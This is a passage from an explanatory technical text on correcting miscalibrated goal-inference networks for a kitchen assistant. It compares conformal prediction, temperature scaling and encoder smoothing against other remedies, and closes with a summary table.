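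Simulating a kitchen visitor takes much less computation than simulating a universe, but recordings of real visitors with known goals are scarce, and the method could help when training on them. A network trained on ten recorded walks would start by giving each goal a probability of one third and stay fairly close to that, instead of memorizing the ten walks. Each answer takes more computation at run time, because the method averages the outputs for many sampled sets of weights and each set needs its own pass through the network.

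### Correcting the output afterwards

A designer who can't retrain the network can still correct its output. Conformal prediction turns the network's posterior into a set of values with guaranteed coverage. In Patel and colleagues' version, the designer runs the network on new simulated cases and scores each case as 1 divided by the probability density the network gave the true value. For 90% coverage, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new person, the set contains every value whose score is at or below the threshold.

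The guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, and for any N. With continuous scores, coverage lies between 90% and 90% plus 1 ÷ (N + 1). Calibration took under a second on each benchmark problem.

Some networks give more useful sets than others. On a time-series model with two unknowns, the 95% regions of a network trained on the ELBO contained the true values only 4% of the time. The correction raised this to 95%, but the regions were nearly twice as large as those of a network trained with cross-entropy, whose coverage was already 93% before correction. On galaxy spectra with 11 unknowns, the ELBO network's coverage rose from 68% to 95% only because its regions grew without limit, since they had to include values whose density the computer had rounded to zero.

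The guarantee also holds only on average across everyone. Suppose, as before, that nine people hold the tea tin for every one who makes the ambiguous walk, and that the network correctly gives each of the nine a 0.95 probability of wanting tea. The 90% conformal set then contains only tea for all ten. It is right for 95% of the people with the tin and 60% of the others, or 91.5% overall. The guarantee is met, but the assistant still has no reason to ask about the ambiguous walk. Patel and colleagues note that one can calibrate separately within groups. Doing so for people who make the walk would add at least coffee to their set.

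Temperature scaling keeps a full list of probabilities and flattens it:

new probability ∝ (network's probability)^(1/T)

The designer chooses the temperature T on labelled cases, usually by minimizing the log score. For the kitchen walk, a temperature of about 2.75 turns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The probability of tea is now right, but those of coffee and soup are still wrong, because a single temperature can't adjust the ratio of coffee to soup independently of the probability of tea. Even so, KL(exact, network) falls from 0.314 to 0.015 nats, and the assistant would now ask before making tea.

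But the same T applies to everyone. At 2.75, the probability of tea for the person holding the tin would drop from 0.95 to 0.66, and the assistant would ask them a needless question. If nine people in ten hold the tin and the network correctly divides their remaining 0.05 between coffee and soup, the temperature with the best average log score is only 1.13. That temperature lowers the probability of tea for the ambiguous walk from 0.90 to 0.87, which is still above the 0.85 at which the assistant stops asking.

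Unlike the earlier remedies, both corrections can compensate for a wrong model of the person, provided the labelled cases come from real people. In the example with two goals, the designer assumed a β of 3 when it was really 1, so the network treated each step as three steps' worth of evidence. A temperature of 3 undoes this exactly, whatever the person does, and turns 0.95 back into 0.73. Few modelling errors are uniform enough for a single temperature to undo them exactly. With simulated cases the correction would do nothing, because the network is already calibrated on those. Patel and colleagues leave misspecified simulators to future work.

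### Smoothing the encoder

A less flexible encoder can help when the gap comes from overfitting, as it did in the case where a larger encoder made inferences on new images worse. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu and colleagues tried adding random noise to the encoder's input during training and, separately, capping the size of its weights. They proved that the encoder's best output under noise is a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training cases, and that more noise extends this compromise to more distant cases.

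Adding enough noise to ten recorded walks that differ only in stride would hide the differences. If six of the ten people wanted tea, three coffee and one soup, cross-entropy training would then lead to probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) instead of near-certainty about each person. But too much noise would also hide the difference between the walk to the cupboard and walks to the fridge.

Under the ELBO, the compromise is a geometric mean, the same kind of average that made the assistant overconfident when it hadn't seen the person visit the fridge. Strong smoothing can therefore itself cause overconfidence.

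On silhouettes, noise reduced the inference gap on new images from 28.9 to 23.4 nats. On characters from many alphabets, the gap went from 12.0 to 12.6 nats, but the decoder still improved, and the average log-probability it gave to new images rose by about 1 nat. Shu and colleagues trained the decoder at the same time, so it could adapt to the smoother encoder. A fixed model of behaviour can't adapt this way, so part of the benefit may not carry over to goal inference.

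Some failures need more specific changes to training. For example, an entropy term kept MindZero from settling on one goal, and mirrored users kept Kim and Kim's reward encoder from ignoring people's answers.

### Which remedy for which error

For a short list of goals, a learned planner with exact Bayes' rule looks like the best choice, because it removes most of the error instead of hiding it in an average. For a long list, the assistant can use a network to propose goals, add some from the prior, and reweight them. Training for coverage and correcting afterwards suit cases where the likelihood is too slow to compute even once. The designer can combine either approach with a correction based on real people, the only method in the table that addresses a wrong model of behaviour.

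| Remedy | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Wrong model of the person | Poor average calibration | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining each answer | Only with resampling | Yes | No | If the model is right | Likelihood and gradient at every step |
| Reweighting | Yes, among proposed goals | Yes, among proposed goals | No | If the model is right | Planning for each proposed goal |
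| Learned planner | Avoids it | Replaces it with errors in the learned values | No | If the model is right | One pass per goal, or a sampler for rewards |
| Coverage penalty or balancing | No | Not directly | No | Yes, often by being too wide | Nothing extra |
| Ensemble or Bayesian network | Partly | Partly | No | Usually | One pass per network or set of weights |
| Conformal sets | No | No | On average, with labelled real people | Yes, guaranteed | Comparison with a threshold |
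| Temperature scaling | No | Partly | Partly, with labelled real people | Mainly for the top goal | Almost nothing |
| Smoothing the encoder | No | Sometimes, on new cases | No | Untested | Nothing extra |
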